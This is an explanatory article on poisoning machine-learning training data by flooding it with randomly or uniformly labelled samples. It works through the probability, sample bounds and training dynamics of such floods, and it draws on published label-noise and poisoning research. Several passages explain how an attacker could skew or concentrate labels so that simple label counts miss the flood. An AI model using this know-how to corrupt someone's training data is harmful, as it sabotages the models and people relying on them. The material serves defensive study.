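# Poisoning labelled training data with large volumes of uninformative samples, and detecting it

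## What it means to flood a training set with uninformative samples

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Most research on it concerns attacks that use a modest number of carefully made samples. In flooding, an attacker instead adds a large number of labelled examples whose labels are unrelated to their inputs, and leaves the genuine examples in place. The training algorithm must then find the real pattern in a dataset that may be mostly noise.

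### Learning from labelled examples

A grower wants software that recognises diseased tomato leaves. She collects 1,000 photographs, and a plant pathologist marks each one "healthy" or "diseased". Each photograph is an input, and its mark is the label. In supervised learning, a training algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, using a loss function to measure the mismatch. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call such a task classification when the labels are discrete, as they are here, and regression when they are continuous.

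The 1,000 photographs form the training set. To find out whether the model has learned anything about disease, the grower also needs a test set of, say, 200 photographs that were not used in training and whose labels she trusts. Comparing the errors on the two sets can reveal two kinds of failure. A model that uses only the average colour of a photograph might get 35% wrong in training and 36% wrong on the test. This is underfitting, in which the model misses the real pattern and has a high error on both sets. A large neural network might instead pick up accidents of the training photographs, such as a thumb in one corner or a particular flowerpot, and get nothing wrong in training but 30% wrong on the test. This is overfitting. It often involves memorisation, in which the model reproduces the label of an individual training example even though no general pattern predicts that label. A flood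 can cause either failure, depending on the model, the training method and the length of training.

### Uninformative samples and how to count them

Suppose the grower needs more photographs and opens a web page where anyone can upload a leaf photograph with a label. One contributor uploads 9,000 real leaf photographs and tosses a coin for each label. These samples are uninformative because the label is statistically independent of the input, meaning P(y | x) = P(y) for every input x and label y. Seeing the photograph does not change the probability of either label. Samples can also be uninformative when the labels are not equally likely. If a contributor marks every leaf "healthy", that label has probability 1 whatever the photograph shows.

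Independence is a property of the process that produced the labels, so a single sample isn't enough to detect it. About half of the coin-toss labels will be correct by chance. A filter that checks labels one at a time has no basis for rejecting the samples that carry them, and little need to, because each looks exactly like a clean sample (one whose label is correct for the task because someone assigned it properly).

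The size of a flood can be measured in two ways. The flood ratio α is the number of uninformative samples added per clean sample. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) uses this measure in its experiments. The noise share ρ is the fraction of the whole training set that is uninformative, so ρ = α/(1 + α) and α = ρ/(1 − ρ). If the flood's labels are uniformly random over m classes, the fraction of correct labels in the training set is (1 + α/m)/(1 + α).

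| Flood ratio α | Noise share ρ | Size of a training set with 1,000 clean samples | Correct labels, 2 classes | Correct labels, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2,000 | 75% | 55% |
| 9 | 90% | 10,000 | 55% | 19% |
| 100 | about 99% | 101,000 | 50.5% | 10.9% |

The bottom row, with ten classes, matches the highest noise level that Rolnick and colleagues tried on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At that level, 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with the 10.1 expected by pure chance. The table also shows that small increases in the noise share near the top of the scale require many more samples. Going from 90% to 99% takes about eleven times as many uninformative samples.

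Security papers mostly report the percentage of the training set that the attacker controls, and their percentages are low by comparison. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, classes a poisoned share of up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium. These shares correspond to flood ratios of only 0.11 and 0.43.

Flooding a training set leaves the clean samples in place. With 1,000 clean photographs and 1,000 with coin-toss labels, ρ is 50% and all the original evidence remains. If the contributor instead overwrote half of the grower's labels with coin tosses, ρ would still be 50%, but only 500 clean photographs would remain. Many earlier studies of label noise overwrote labels in this way, so they mixed the effect of more noise with the effect of less evidence. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects and found that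 losing correct examples did more damage than adding noisy ones.

### Four kinds of flood

The coin-toss flood of real leaf photographs is an in-distribution flood, because its inputs look like the task's real inputs and only the labels are wrong. Rolnick and colleagues built theirs by reusing images, each of which appeared once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones. They also tested fresh images on MNIST, with 2,500 clean labels, and found essentially no difference. An attacker who has no leaf photographs of his own could therefore do similar damage by copying the grower's, though exact duplicates with contradictory labels are easier to spot.

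A contributor might also upload pictures of shoes and cars, each marked "healthy" or "diseased" at random. Rolnick and colleagues imitated this case with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a similar but separate set. Accuracy dropped about half as much as it did when the randomly labelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself.

Pure static does even less harm. When the same researchers added white noise, with pixel mean and variance matched to CIFAR-10, accuracy did not drop at any noise level they tried. They connect this with earlier evidence that neural networks can fit random inputs. Static resembles no photograph, so the network can plausibly handle it separately, without affecting how it handles real pictures. If so, the practical effect of such a flood is to use up storage and computing time. All three comparisons come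 from one six-layer network on one dataset, so the order of the effects is better established than their sizes.

The remaining kind of flood is also in-distribution and consists of real leaf photographs that all carry the same label, here "healthy". Suppose the contributor's leaves are the same mixture as the grower's and α is 9. Among ten leaves with a given diseased look, on average one comes from the grower and is labelled "diseased", while nine come from the flood and are labelled "healthy". The best fit to such data is to answer "healthy" every time, and this is true whenever α exceeds 1. With coin-toss labels at the same ratio, an average of 5.5 of the ten leaves would be labelled "diseased" and 4.5 "healthy", so the correct label would still be in the majority.

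Rolnick and colleagues skewed their random labels towards particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one on MNIST, but they did not test a single-label flood. The network stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was nearly as likely as the correct one. That fits the arithmetic, although their skewed labels depended on the true class and so were not strictly uninformative. A single-label flood does more damage but is easier to detect. If half of the grower's own leaves are healthy, the flood raises the share of "healthy" labels from 50% to 95%, which a simple count would reveal.

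Adding many correctly labelled duplicates causes a different problem. If someone uploads each of the grower's photographs nine more times with the right label, each label still depends on its picture, and the average loss over the training set is unchanged. Training takes longer, and the model learns nothing new. If some photographs are copied more than others, the model will give them too much weight, but what it learns from them is still true, and removing the duplicates restores the balance.

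### What the attacker needs

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists the capabilities an attacker may have, including control over the training data, model, test data and source code, and the ability to query the finished model. Flooding requires only the ability to insert training samples and choose their labels. The attacker cannot delete or alter the clean samples. Under the taxonomy, an attack is white-box when the attacker knows the whole system and black-box when he knows almost nothing about it. Flooding works in the black-box setting because the attacker needs to know only the accepted file format and the list of labels. For an in-distribution flood, he also needs a supply of plausible inputs.

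Control over the labels is probably the condition that attackers most often fail to meet. In malware detection, for example, anyone may submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other external methods supply the labels. An outsider can therefore flood the platform with files but cannot assign them random labels.

The other constraint is how many samples an attacker can insert. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have taken over 0.01% of a very large web-scraped dataset, such as LAION-400M, by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to. For 400 million items, that is 40,000 samples. This might be plenty for a backdoor, but it is negligible as a flood, with α at about 0.0001. High flood ratios are realistic where the clean set is small or where anyone can contribute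 with little effort, as on the grower's upload page.

The attacker also can't expect the damage to stay hidden for long. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attacks that lower accuracy across the board usually show up in ordinary performance metrics. To see the drop, the victim needs a test set that the flood has not reached. A trusted set, a small collection of examples with independently verified labels, serves this purpose and several others in defence. But the grower learns from a poor test score only that something is wrong. She has already paid for the training, and she still has to work out which of her 10,000 photographs to throw away.

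### Where flooding sits among poisoning attacks

Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning into three categories. Indiscriminate attacks raise the model's error on test samples in general, targeted attacks cause mistakes on particular samples, and backdoor attacks make the model respond to a hidden trigger. They associate indiscriminate attacks with a loss of availability, the computer security term for whether legitimate users can use a system at all. Flooding is an indiscriminate attack, and it fits the survey's notation, in which the poisoned training set is the clean samples plus a separate set of poisoning samples.

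Flooding is easy to confuse with several related attacks. Label flipping replaces correct labels with wrong ones, which also reduces the number of clean samples. Crafted poison consists of samples that the attacker has chosen or optimised to do the most harm to a particular learner, and each can do much more harm than an uninformative sample. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, and leaves the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs nearly unchanged. Imperceptible perturbation alters existing samples by amounts too small to notice and keeps their labels.

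Randomly flipped labels still carry information about the image, even though they look like noise, because a flipped label is never the true one. In a two-class task, anyone who knows that a label was flipped can recover the true one. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images an incorrect label chosen at random. At 20% on MNIST, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%, while that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. These figures do not carry over to floods, because flipping 1,600 labels also removed 1,600 clean samples from the training set.

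Papers differ on what counts as an "availability attack". The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies the term to anything that reduces a model's overall utility, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, treat "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" as synonyms. Vassilev and colleagues use a broader definition that includes attacks on a finished model's energy use and response time. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, reserve the term for imperceptible changes to existing samples and call it "indiscriminate" poisoning when the attacker adds new ones. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also discusses availability attacks only as imperceptible changes to existing samples.

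Yu and Sakuma report that earlier availability attacks, in their narrow sense of the term, need to alter every sample and lose much of their effect once 20% of the data is clean. Flooding by definition leaves all the clean data in place, so this finding doesn't show whether flooding works.

Taxonomies of poisoning attacks rarely give flooding its own category. Zhao and colleagues sort poisoning algorithms into six families, none defined by volume, and mention injecting a large number of samples only as an example of an attack with broad scope. *SAGE* sorts attacks by whether they are targeted and by whether they change labels or features, which leaves no obvious place for new samples with meaningless labels. The nearest entry in the NIST taxonomy is label flipping, which Vassilev and colleagues define loosely enough to cover newly generated examples with incorrect labels. They note that label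 flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to succeed, and most of the attacks they then describe are optimised.

### Evidence from accidental noise

Most of what is known about floods therefore comes from researchers who were not studying attacks. Those who train on images from the web, or on labels from cheap annotators, want to know how many wrong labels a model can tolerate, and random labels are the simplest way to simulate the problem. Rolnick and colleagues ran their dilution experiments for this reason. They assume that bad labels come from an unknown random process, not an adversary, and repeat this in their conclusion. Security surveys also draw on this work. Zhao and colleagues, for example, support their account of label flipping with experiments in which networks fitted completely random labels.

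The borrowing is reasonable for the damage done by a plain random flood, because 9,000 labels chosen by coin toss have the same effect whether they come from a careless annotator or a hostile one. But an adversary, unlike a random process, can choose to give every sample the same label, confine the flood to one class, or look at the victim's filter and submit whatever passes it.

The victim in these experiments is also unusually well prepared. At every noise level, Rolnick and colleagues trained separate models with several learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training), kept whichever performed best, and measured accuracy on a test set without noisy labels. A grower unaware of the flood would keep her usual settings, and if she set aside her test photographs after the uploads came in, most of her test labels could be random too. Published accuracies under heavy noise are therefore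 closer to what a well-informed defender can achieve than to what an unsuspecting one would get. Detection rates measured on accidental noise need similar caution, because nobody in those experiments was trying to evade the detector.

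## How random labels weaken the evidence in a dataset

If the flood is in-distribution, we can use basic probability to calculate how much harder the random labels make it to find the real pattern. The result depends heavily on how many clean samples the grower has of each kind of leaf and on whether the flood's labels are balanced.

### The mixture of labels

Consider all the photographs in the flooded training set that share an input x, or for practical purposes the same look. Write P(k | x) for the probability that a clean sample with this input has label k, and q_k for the proportion of the flood's labels that are k. A photograph picked at random from the group is clean with probability 1 − ρ and comes from the flood with probability ρ. The probability that it has label k is therefore

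P′(k | x) = (1 − ρ)P(k | x) + ρq_k.

This assumes the flood contains the same mixture of leaves as the clean data. If it doesn't, ρ differs from one look to another.

When the flood's labels are uniformly random over K classes, q_k is 1/K for every class. The flood then adds the same amount to each class, so the most likely class stays the most likely, but its lead over any other class is multiplied by 1 − ρ. For a look that was always labelled "diseased" in the clean data, a flood with α = 9 and labels chosen by coin toss cuts the lead from 100 percentage points to 10, the 55-to-45 split seen earlier.

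Skewed labels can change the order. By the same formula, a wrong class k overtakes the correct class j when

α(q_k − q_j) > P(j | x) − P(k | x).

If there are two classes and the clean labels contain no errors, the right-hand side is 1. A flood marked entirely "healthy" has q_k − q_j = 1, which gives the α = 1 threshold already noted for single-label floods. At higher flood ratios, a much milder skew is enough. At α = 9, the difference need only exceed 1/9, which a contributor can achieve by marking 56% of his leaves "healthy" and 44% "diseased". This skew would be hard to detect from a count of the labels. If half of the grower's own leaves are healthy, the flood raises the proportion of "healthy" labels from 50% to about 55%, whereas a single-label flood of the same size would raise it to 95%.

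Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, prove a more general result for two classes, in which the chance of a wrong label may depend on both the input and the true class. They had accidental errors in mind, such as mistakes in coding or in cheap crowdsourced labels. Substituting a flood's error rates into their condition gives the inequality above. They also bound a classifier's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. For a coin-toss flood, the excess error on true labels is at most 1 + α times the excess error on the flooded labels. At α = 9, a model with an excess error of one percentage point on flooded labels could have an excess error of up to ten points on true labels.

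### A vote among identical leaves

The mixture formula describes averages, but a real training set has a limited number of leaves with each appearance, so random labelling may by chance favour the wrong label.

Suppose ten clean photographs look alike and are all correctly marked "diseased", and the flood adds 90 more like them with labels chosen by coin toss. If each label counts as a vote, the clean photographs give "diseased" a lead of 10. Each coin toss moves the lead up or down by one, so 90 of them change it by zero on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the random variation) of √90, or about 9.5. The expected lead is only slightly more than one standard deviation, so the wrong label wins about 15% of the time, with ties settled by another coin toss.

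With 100 clean votes and 900 coin tosses, the noise share is the same, but the average lead is now 100 and its standard deviation is only 30. The chance of a wrong majority falls to about 0.04%.

| Clean votes | Coin tosses | α | Lead in standard deviations | Chance of the wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 1.05 | about 15% |
| 100 | 900 | 9 | 3.3 | about 0.04% |
| 100 | 9,000 | 90 | 1.05 | about 15% |
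| 1,000 | 90,000 | 90 | 3.3 | about 0.04% |

With K classes, a random vote goes to the correct class with probability 1/K and to any particular rival with the same probability, so its effect on the lead over that rival has variance 2/K. For n clean votes and αn random ones, the expected lead is n and its standard deviation is √(2αn/K), so the lead is √(nK/(2α)) standard deviations. Keeping it at z standard deviations takes n = 2αz²/K clean votes, which is proportional to α. Extra classes help because they split the random votes. With ten classes, ten clean votes against 90 random ones give a lead of 2.4 standard deviations over each rival, and the chance that any of the nine rivals wins is at most about 8%.

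The share of noise alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage. If the grower's 1,000 clean photographs fall into ten equally common looks, she can add 9,000 photographs labelled by coin toss and the majority label will almost always still be right for all ten. If she needs to distinguish 100 looks to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, each look has only ten clean labels, and the majority will probably be wrong for about 15 of them. The same amount of noise can leave the evidence for obvious cases intact while ruining it for fine distinctions and rare diseases.

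Real photographs are never exactly alike, so a model has to combine the labels of similar ones, as the image networks in the dilution experiments by Rolnick and colleagues had to. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier does this explicitly by taking the majority label among the k training examples closest to the new input. If k is 1 and α is 9, it copies a wrong label about 45% of the time, even when every nearby leaf truly has the same condition. Cannings and colleagues show that the classifier still approaches the best possible accuracy under uniform noise, provided k grows suitably with the dataset. They contrast this result with an earlier study that found the classifier fragile on small problems with small values of k.

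Collecting more data doesn't help against a flood skewed enough to reverse the expected majority. If the clean set and the flood both grow tenfold, the wrong label is even more likely to be in the majority.

### How many samples are enough

A learner usually has to choose among many possible rules, each of which may be right on some inputs and wrong on others. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives a number of samples that is sufficient for two classes when the teacher makes random, independent mistakes. This model is called random classification noise, and η is the probability that a label is wrong. In a coin-toss flood, half of the random labels are right by chance, so η = ρ/2 and 1 − 2η = 1 − ρ = 1/(1 + α).

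The noise rate η must be below 1/2, because at exactly 1/2 the labels contain no information about the true rule. Adding any finite number of samples with coin-toss labels keeps η below 1/2 as long as the training set contains some clean samples.

The method is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why this works. A rule with true error R disagrees with a noisy label either because the label is right and the rule is wrong, or because the label is wrong and the rule is right. Adding the two probabilities gives

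expected disagreement = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

A better rule therefore always has a lower expected disagreement as long as the noise rate is below 1/2, but the difference shrinks as the rate approaches 1/2. At α = 9, a perfect rule disagrees with 45% of the labels and random guessing with 50%. A test set of 200 equally contaminated photographs would not reliably separate the two, because chance alone moves the measured rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

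Suppose the grower wants an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, and has a finite set H of candidate rules that includes the true one. The expected disagreement of any rule with an error of ε or more is at least ε(1 − 2η) above that of the true rule. She is safe if she measures every rule's disagreement to within half of that gap. Measuring a proportion twice as precisely takes four times as many samples, so the gap enters the answer squared. The number of samples that suffices is

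m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²],

where |H| is the number of candidate rules. For a coin-toss flood, the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² equals (1 + α)². That is the growth in the whole training set. Only one sample in 1 + α is clean, so the number of clean samples in the bound grows as 1 + α, in line with the voting calculation.

Diochnos gives an example in which the best rule can be found by majority vote. Suppose the grower replaces each photograph with a checklist of ten yes-or-no symptoms, and the diagnosis depends only on how many are present. There are eleven possible counts, and so 2¹¹, or 2,048, candidate rules. The rule with the fewest disagreements assigns each count its majority label. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2,260 samples as the noise rate approaches zero. At α = 9 it gives about 226,000, of which about 22,600 are clean.

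These figures are conservative because the guarantee has to hold for any mixture of leaves. If all eleven counts were equally common, 1,100 clean samples would give each count the 100 clean votes used in the earlier example. Diochnos notes that Laird later improved the bound so that it grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². How the figures depend on α is more useful to a defender than their absolute values.

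The grower doesn't need to know η in advance. The lowest disagreement rate among her candidate rules approaches η as the sample grows, so a lowest rate of 45% suggests that about 90% of the samples are noise. Angluin and Laird used this in a procedure that tries upper limits of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on until one fits the data. The procedure requires the true rule to be among the candidates and enough samples for the size of the candidate set. A network that can memorise random labels may reach zero disagreement on its training data, in which case the rate can't be used to estimate how much of the data is noise.

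### When the attacker also chooses the inputs

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied an adversary who supplies a fixed average share of the samples and can choose both their inputs and their labels. They proved that if this share reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is ε malicious samples per clean one, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, however many samples it receives. For an error of 10%, the limit is about 9% of all samples, or about 100 malicious samples for every 1,000 clean ones.

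Diochnos gives a short version of the proof. Suppose 10% of leaves have one unusual look, and two candidate rules differ only in how they label those leaves. The attacker submits only mislabelled leaves with this look, until they are as numerous as the clean leaves that have it. Both labels now occur equally often for the unusual look, and the data would be the same whichever rule was true. The learner can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it mislabels that 10% of leaves. More data in the same proportions would not show which rule is true.

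The attacker's samples in this proof all have the same input and the same label. Because the label is constant within that batch, it is uninformative by definition, and the worst case is a flood of one label aimed at one kind of leaf. This attack needs only 100 samples, whereas the grower could often withstand 9,000 samples labelled by coin toss. However, the attacker must know which leaf appearance to target and what its true label is. The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every possible mixture of leaves, so an attacker facing a particular dataset may need more samples.

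An attacker who controls only the labels is much weaker than one who also controls the inputs. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan in which the adversary may choose the labels at randomly selected positions but cannot choose the inputs. The same sample bound applies, except that η is now the share of labels the adversary controls. Each label the adversary leaves correct helps the true rule at least as much as any bad one. For an in-distribution flood, that share is ρ instead of ρ/2, so the bound guarantees that no choice of labels can defeat a learner with enough data while α is below 1. This is also the threshold at which a single-label flood starts to overturn the majority.

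Purely random labels also do more damage when they are concentrated on one look. Suppose the grower has ten looks with 100 clean photographs each. Spreading 9,000 coin-toss labels evenly gives the 0.04% chance of error in the table's second row. Putting all 9,000 on one look raises its α to 90 and its chance of a wrong majority to about 15%, and leaves the other nine looks unaffected. If the added labels were all wrong instead of random, 101 would guarantee a wrong majority for that look. Someone who could relabel the grower's own photographs would need to change only 51, since each change removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one.

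### Learners that cannot use the evidence

The sample bound assumes that the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird showed that this search can be intractable even for simple kinds of rule. Linear classifiers separate two classes with a flat boundary. Under adversarial noise, finding one that does appreciably better than guessing is NP-hard even when a nearly perfect one exists, so no efficient algorithm is likely to manage it in every case (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020, *Noise in Classification*).

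Random noise is easier to handle. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a chapter from Kearns and Vazirani's textbook, shows that any method that relies only on estimated probabilities, and never on individual examples, has an efficient version that tolerates random label errors. Some tasks have no such method, such as learning a parity function, which indicates whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. This is easy with clean labels, but Diochnos notes that researchers widely believe it to be computationally hard with random errors. Diagnosing leaves probably doesn't resemble learning parity, but the example shows that having enough information in a dataset doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm can extract it.

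A learner can also fail because it makes assumptions that the flood violates. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same spread for both classes, and draws a straight boundary between them. Cannings and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 90% of the points in one class and 10% in the other, after flipping 30% of the training labels at random. This matches a coin-toss flood with α = 1.5. The nearest-neighbour and support vector machine classifiers performed fairly well, particularly with large training sets. LDA's error stayed above the lowest possible error of 7.0% however much data it received.

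Each noisy class in this simulation mixes points from both true classes, so LDA misjudges the centres, spread and frequency of the true classes. With unlimited data, its formulas give an error of about 8.6%. The increase in overall error is small, but LDA would miss about 84% of the rare class, compared with 54% for the best classifier. When the two true classes are equally common, the distortions cancel and LDA is robust to uniform noise.

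Long and Servedio (2010) identified a related weakness in boosting methods that minimise a convex loss. Boosting combines many simple classifiers into a stronger one, and a convex loss is a bowl-shaped measure of error that is easy to minimise because it has no false low points. A small example like theirs shows the mechanism in logistic regression, which also minimises a convex loss.

Suppose the grower takes two measurements of each leaf. A quarter of diseased leaves measure (1, 0), a quarter measure (0.02, 0.1) and half measure (0.02, −0.02). Healthy leaves follow the same pattern with both signs reversed. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and answers "diseased" if the total is positive. Weights of 1 and 0 classify every leaf correctly, and so do the weights learned from clean labels if training runs long enough.

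After samples with coin-toss labels are added at α = 9, the correct label has a 55% majority in every group, and the best score for each diseased group would be about 0.2. The group at (1, 0) keeps the first weight near 0.2, so that weight adds almost nothing to the other groups' scores. Increasing the second weight to about 1.1 raises the score at (0.02, 0.1) and reduces the overall loss, but it also pushes the scores of the two groups at (0.02, −0.02) below zero. The model then misclassifies half of all leaves, despite unlimited data and a correct majority in every group. A more flexible model could avoid this by giving each group its own score.

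### Why predicted probabilities flatten

Many classifiers output a probability for each class, and the usual training loss is lowest when these probabilities match the label frequencies in the training set. After a flood, a model that fits those frequencies well outputs P′(k | x) instead of P(k | x). With two classes and coin-toss labels, a true probability p becomes η + (1 − 2η)p. At α = 9, every prediction lies between 45% and 55%, even for leaves whose condition is obvious.

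This has no effect on accuracy if the grower always accepts the more likely class, but it matters if she acts on the probabilities. If she sprays only when the model gives at least a 90% chance of disease, she will never spray. If she inspects any leaf above 20% because missing a diseased one is costly, she will inspect every leaf.

Anyone who knows the noise rate η can undo the flattening by calculating p = (P′ − η)/(1 − 2η). *Learning in the Presence of Noise* uses the same correction to recover true probabilities from noisy samples. The correction also multiplies any error in the estimate by 1 + α. For example, if a leaf's true chance of disease is 50%, the flooded data would also justify an estimate of 50%. If the model outputs 52% instead, the corrected probability at α = 9 is 70%.

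## Underfitting: when noise drowns the learning signal

A balanced flood leaves the correct label in the majority across the whole dataset, but a neural network learns in many small steps, each based on a few examples, and in any one step the random labels can outweigh the clean ones. If training ends before the clean labels have had enough effect, the model underfits. The grower can't diagnose this from the error on her flooded training set, because even a perfect disease detector disagrees with 45% of the labels when α is 9. A high error on clean examples, including those the model trained on, is a sign of underfitting.

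### One training step on a mixed batch

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of training examples and calculates a gradient for each, which shows how changing the model's weights would change the loss on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss.

At α = 9, a batch of 100 photographs that share one diseased look contains about ten clean photographs and 90 from a coin-toss flood. At the start of training, the model gives both labels a probability of 50%, so a "diseased" label and a "healthy" one push the weights equally hard in opposite directions. The pushes add up like the votes in the earlier example, and the ten from clean photographs barely exceed the typical random variation from the other 90. A larger batch gives a clearer direction because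 the signal grows in proportion to the batch size, while the noise grows only with its square root.

The average signal in a batch is 1 + α times weaker than in clean data. Restoring the signal-to-noise ratio takes a batch about (1 + α)² times larger, if individual gradients vary as much in clean data as in flooded data. By this estimate, a batch of 128 at α = 9 gives about as clear a direction as one or two clean examples. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) derives the same factor for whole datasets. Random label errors at rate η multiply the effective sample size by (1 − 2η)², which equals 1/(1 + α)² when the labels of the added samples are coin tosses.

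Khan and Misri (2026) provide a rough check of the formula in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a text classifier on 2,818 examples labelled by a language model. After they replaced a fifth of the labels with wrong ones, the set was as useful as about 1,098 clean examples, or 39% of its size. The formula gives 36% for two classes. The agreement may be partly luck, since some of their questions had up to twelve possible answers and the 39% comes from a single training run.

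Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, measured the cancellation in an untrained copy of GPT-2, a small language model, after replacing some of the words it had to predict with random ones. The cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, averaged 0.52 for clean examples and 0.001 for corrupted ones. With half the data corrupted, doubling the batch from four to eight increased the summed clean gradient by 88% and the summed noise by 45%, close to the 100% and 41% that the simple model predicts. The measurement covers one layer before any training, but *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise* (2024) also reports that the gradients from correct and wrong labels are perpendicular on average, in batches of eight during training.

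The effects of random labels cancel only if the labels are balanced. If every added example has the same label, they all push the model toward that label, and a larger batch strengthens that push as much as it strengthens the signal. Peng and Jin tested a related case on CIFAR-10, in which every wrong label was the class listed after the true one. When a third of the labels were wrong, accuracy was 88.0%, about the same as with randomly chosen wrong labels (89.2%). When half were wrong, it was 40.7%, compared with 85.4%. These labels were not uninformative, because they depended on the true class, but the results show how abruptly consistent errors dominate once they are as common as correct labels.

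### The noisy loss

Rolnick and colleagues worked out what a network would learn if each batch were so large that chance played no part. Suppose there are m classes, the true class of an input is f, and the model gives class k the probability ŷ_k. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log ŷ for whichever class the label names. In a flood with uniformly random labels, a label comes from the clean set with probability 1/(1 + α), and it is a random label naming class k with probability α/[m(1 + α)]. Weighting the loss by these probabilities gives the noisy loss:

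H_α = −[1/(1 + α)] log ŷ_f − [α/(m(1 + α))] Σ_k log ŷ_k.

The first term is smallest when the model is certain of the true class. The second is smallest when all m probabilities are equal and rises without limit as any of them approaches zero, so it pulls predictions towards uniform. The two terms balance when the predictions match the label frequencies in the flooded set, which is the flattening described earlier. With ten classes and α = 100, the true class gets 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. The true class still has the highest probability, so the model can still classify every example correctly.

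Rolnick and colleagues describe a larger α as shrinking the true gradient without changing its direction. This is exactly true when all predictions are uniform, as they roughly are at the start of training, because the second term then has zero gradient. As the model becomes more confident, that term opposes the model's predictions most strongly on the examples where it is most confident, so the gradient's direction changes too.

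Learning the real pattern also reduces the loss on noisy labels very little. With two classes and clean labels, going from guessing to perfect prediction reduces the average loss from 0.693 to zero. At α = 9, the loss can't fall below 0.688 unless the network memorises individual labels.

Khan and Misri observed the pull towards uniform predictions in their text classifier. With clean training labels, its average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 40% of the labels wrong, its average confidence was 24.3 points below its accuracy. Some of this underconfidence may come from a later step in which their software adjusted the model's confidence using examples that also had wrong labels.

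### The dilution experiments of 2017

Rolnick and colleagues tested whether such a weak signal is enough to learn from in practice by adding α randomly labelled images for each clean one. They used batches of 128 and the best of five learning rates at each noise level.

A convolutional network, which detects local patterns in images, reached 91% accuracy on MNIST at α = 100. At that noise level, a batch of 128 contained fewer than 1.3 clean images on average, so the network must have accumulated the signal over many steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85% at α = 10. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the correct class was among the top five predictions 70% of the time at α = 5. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only about 40% accuracy on MNIST at α = 100.

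These results depended on the size of the clean set. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50, roughly the growth that the sample bounds predict. Above these thresholds, more clean data helped little. Poisoning at α = 10 would therefore ruin a training set of a few hundred digits but hardly affect one of 10,000.

Gradients may also explain why randomly labelled images from outside the task did less harm in these experiments, and why white noise did the least. An image's random label affects the task only through weights that the task's own images also use, and white noise probably uses few of them.

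These results apply only to non-adversarial noise. Even then, Rolnick and colleagues noted that clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones, so their findings don't show that adding large volumes of uninformative samples is harmless.

### Batch size and learning rate

The same study trained a two-layer network on MNIST with batch sizes from 32 to 256 and found that larger batches made training more robust to noise. To simulate an infinite batch, the researchers trained on clean labels with the noisy loss H_α in place of cross-entropy, and accuracy did not fall as α increased. They concluded that noisy labels reduce the effective batch size, and that a larger batch is a simple way to compensate.

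However, the simulation removes more than the randomness of individual steps. With H_α, each image has the exact average of random labels, so no image can have an unlucky majority of wrong labels, and there are no individual wrong labels to memorise. A grower who puts all 10,000 flooded photographs into one batch still has both problems. The experiment therefore shows that flattening the loss did no harm by itself, but it can't show how much of the remaining damage came from small batches.

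Lowering the learning rate is another way to average out noise. A network that takes smaller steps moves less in response to any one batch, so its weights reflect a longer run of examples. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer network, Rolnick and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as the noise increased. The best rate for clean data was 1, which became unstable once they added noise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) gives a heuristic calculation for a simplified mathematical model, which also suggests that the rate tuned on clean data becomes too high once the noise passes a threshold.

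High learning rates seem to work better in other experiments. *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) reports that rates near 0.1 made networks less prone to fit wrong labels on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with 20% or 40% uniform label noise. The networks began to fit those labels when the rate dropped. The two findings probably concern different dangers. Small steps keep the noise from drowning the signal when clean examples are scarce in each batch, but they also make it easier for a network to memorise wrong labels when it trains on the same ones many times.

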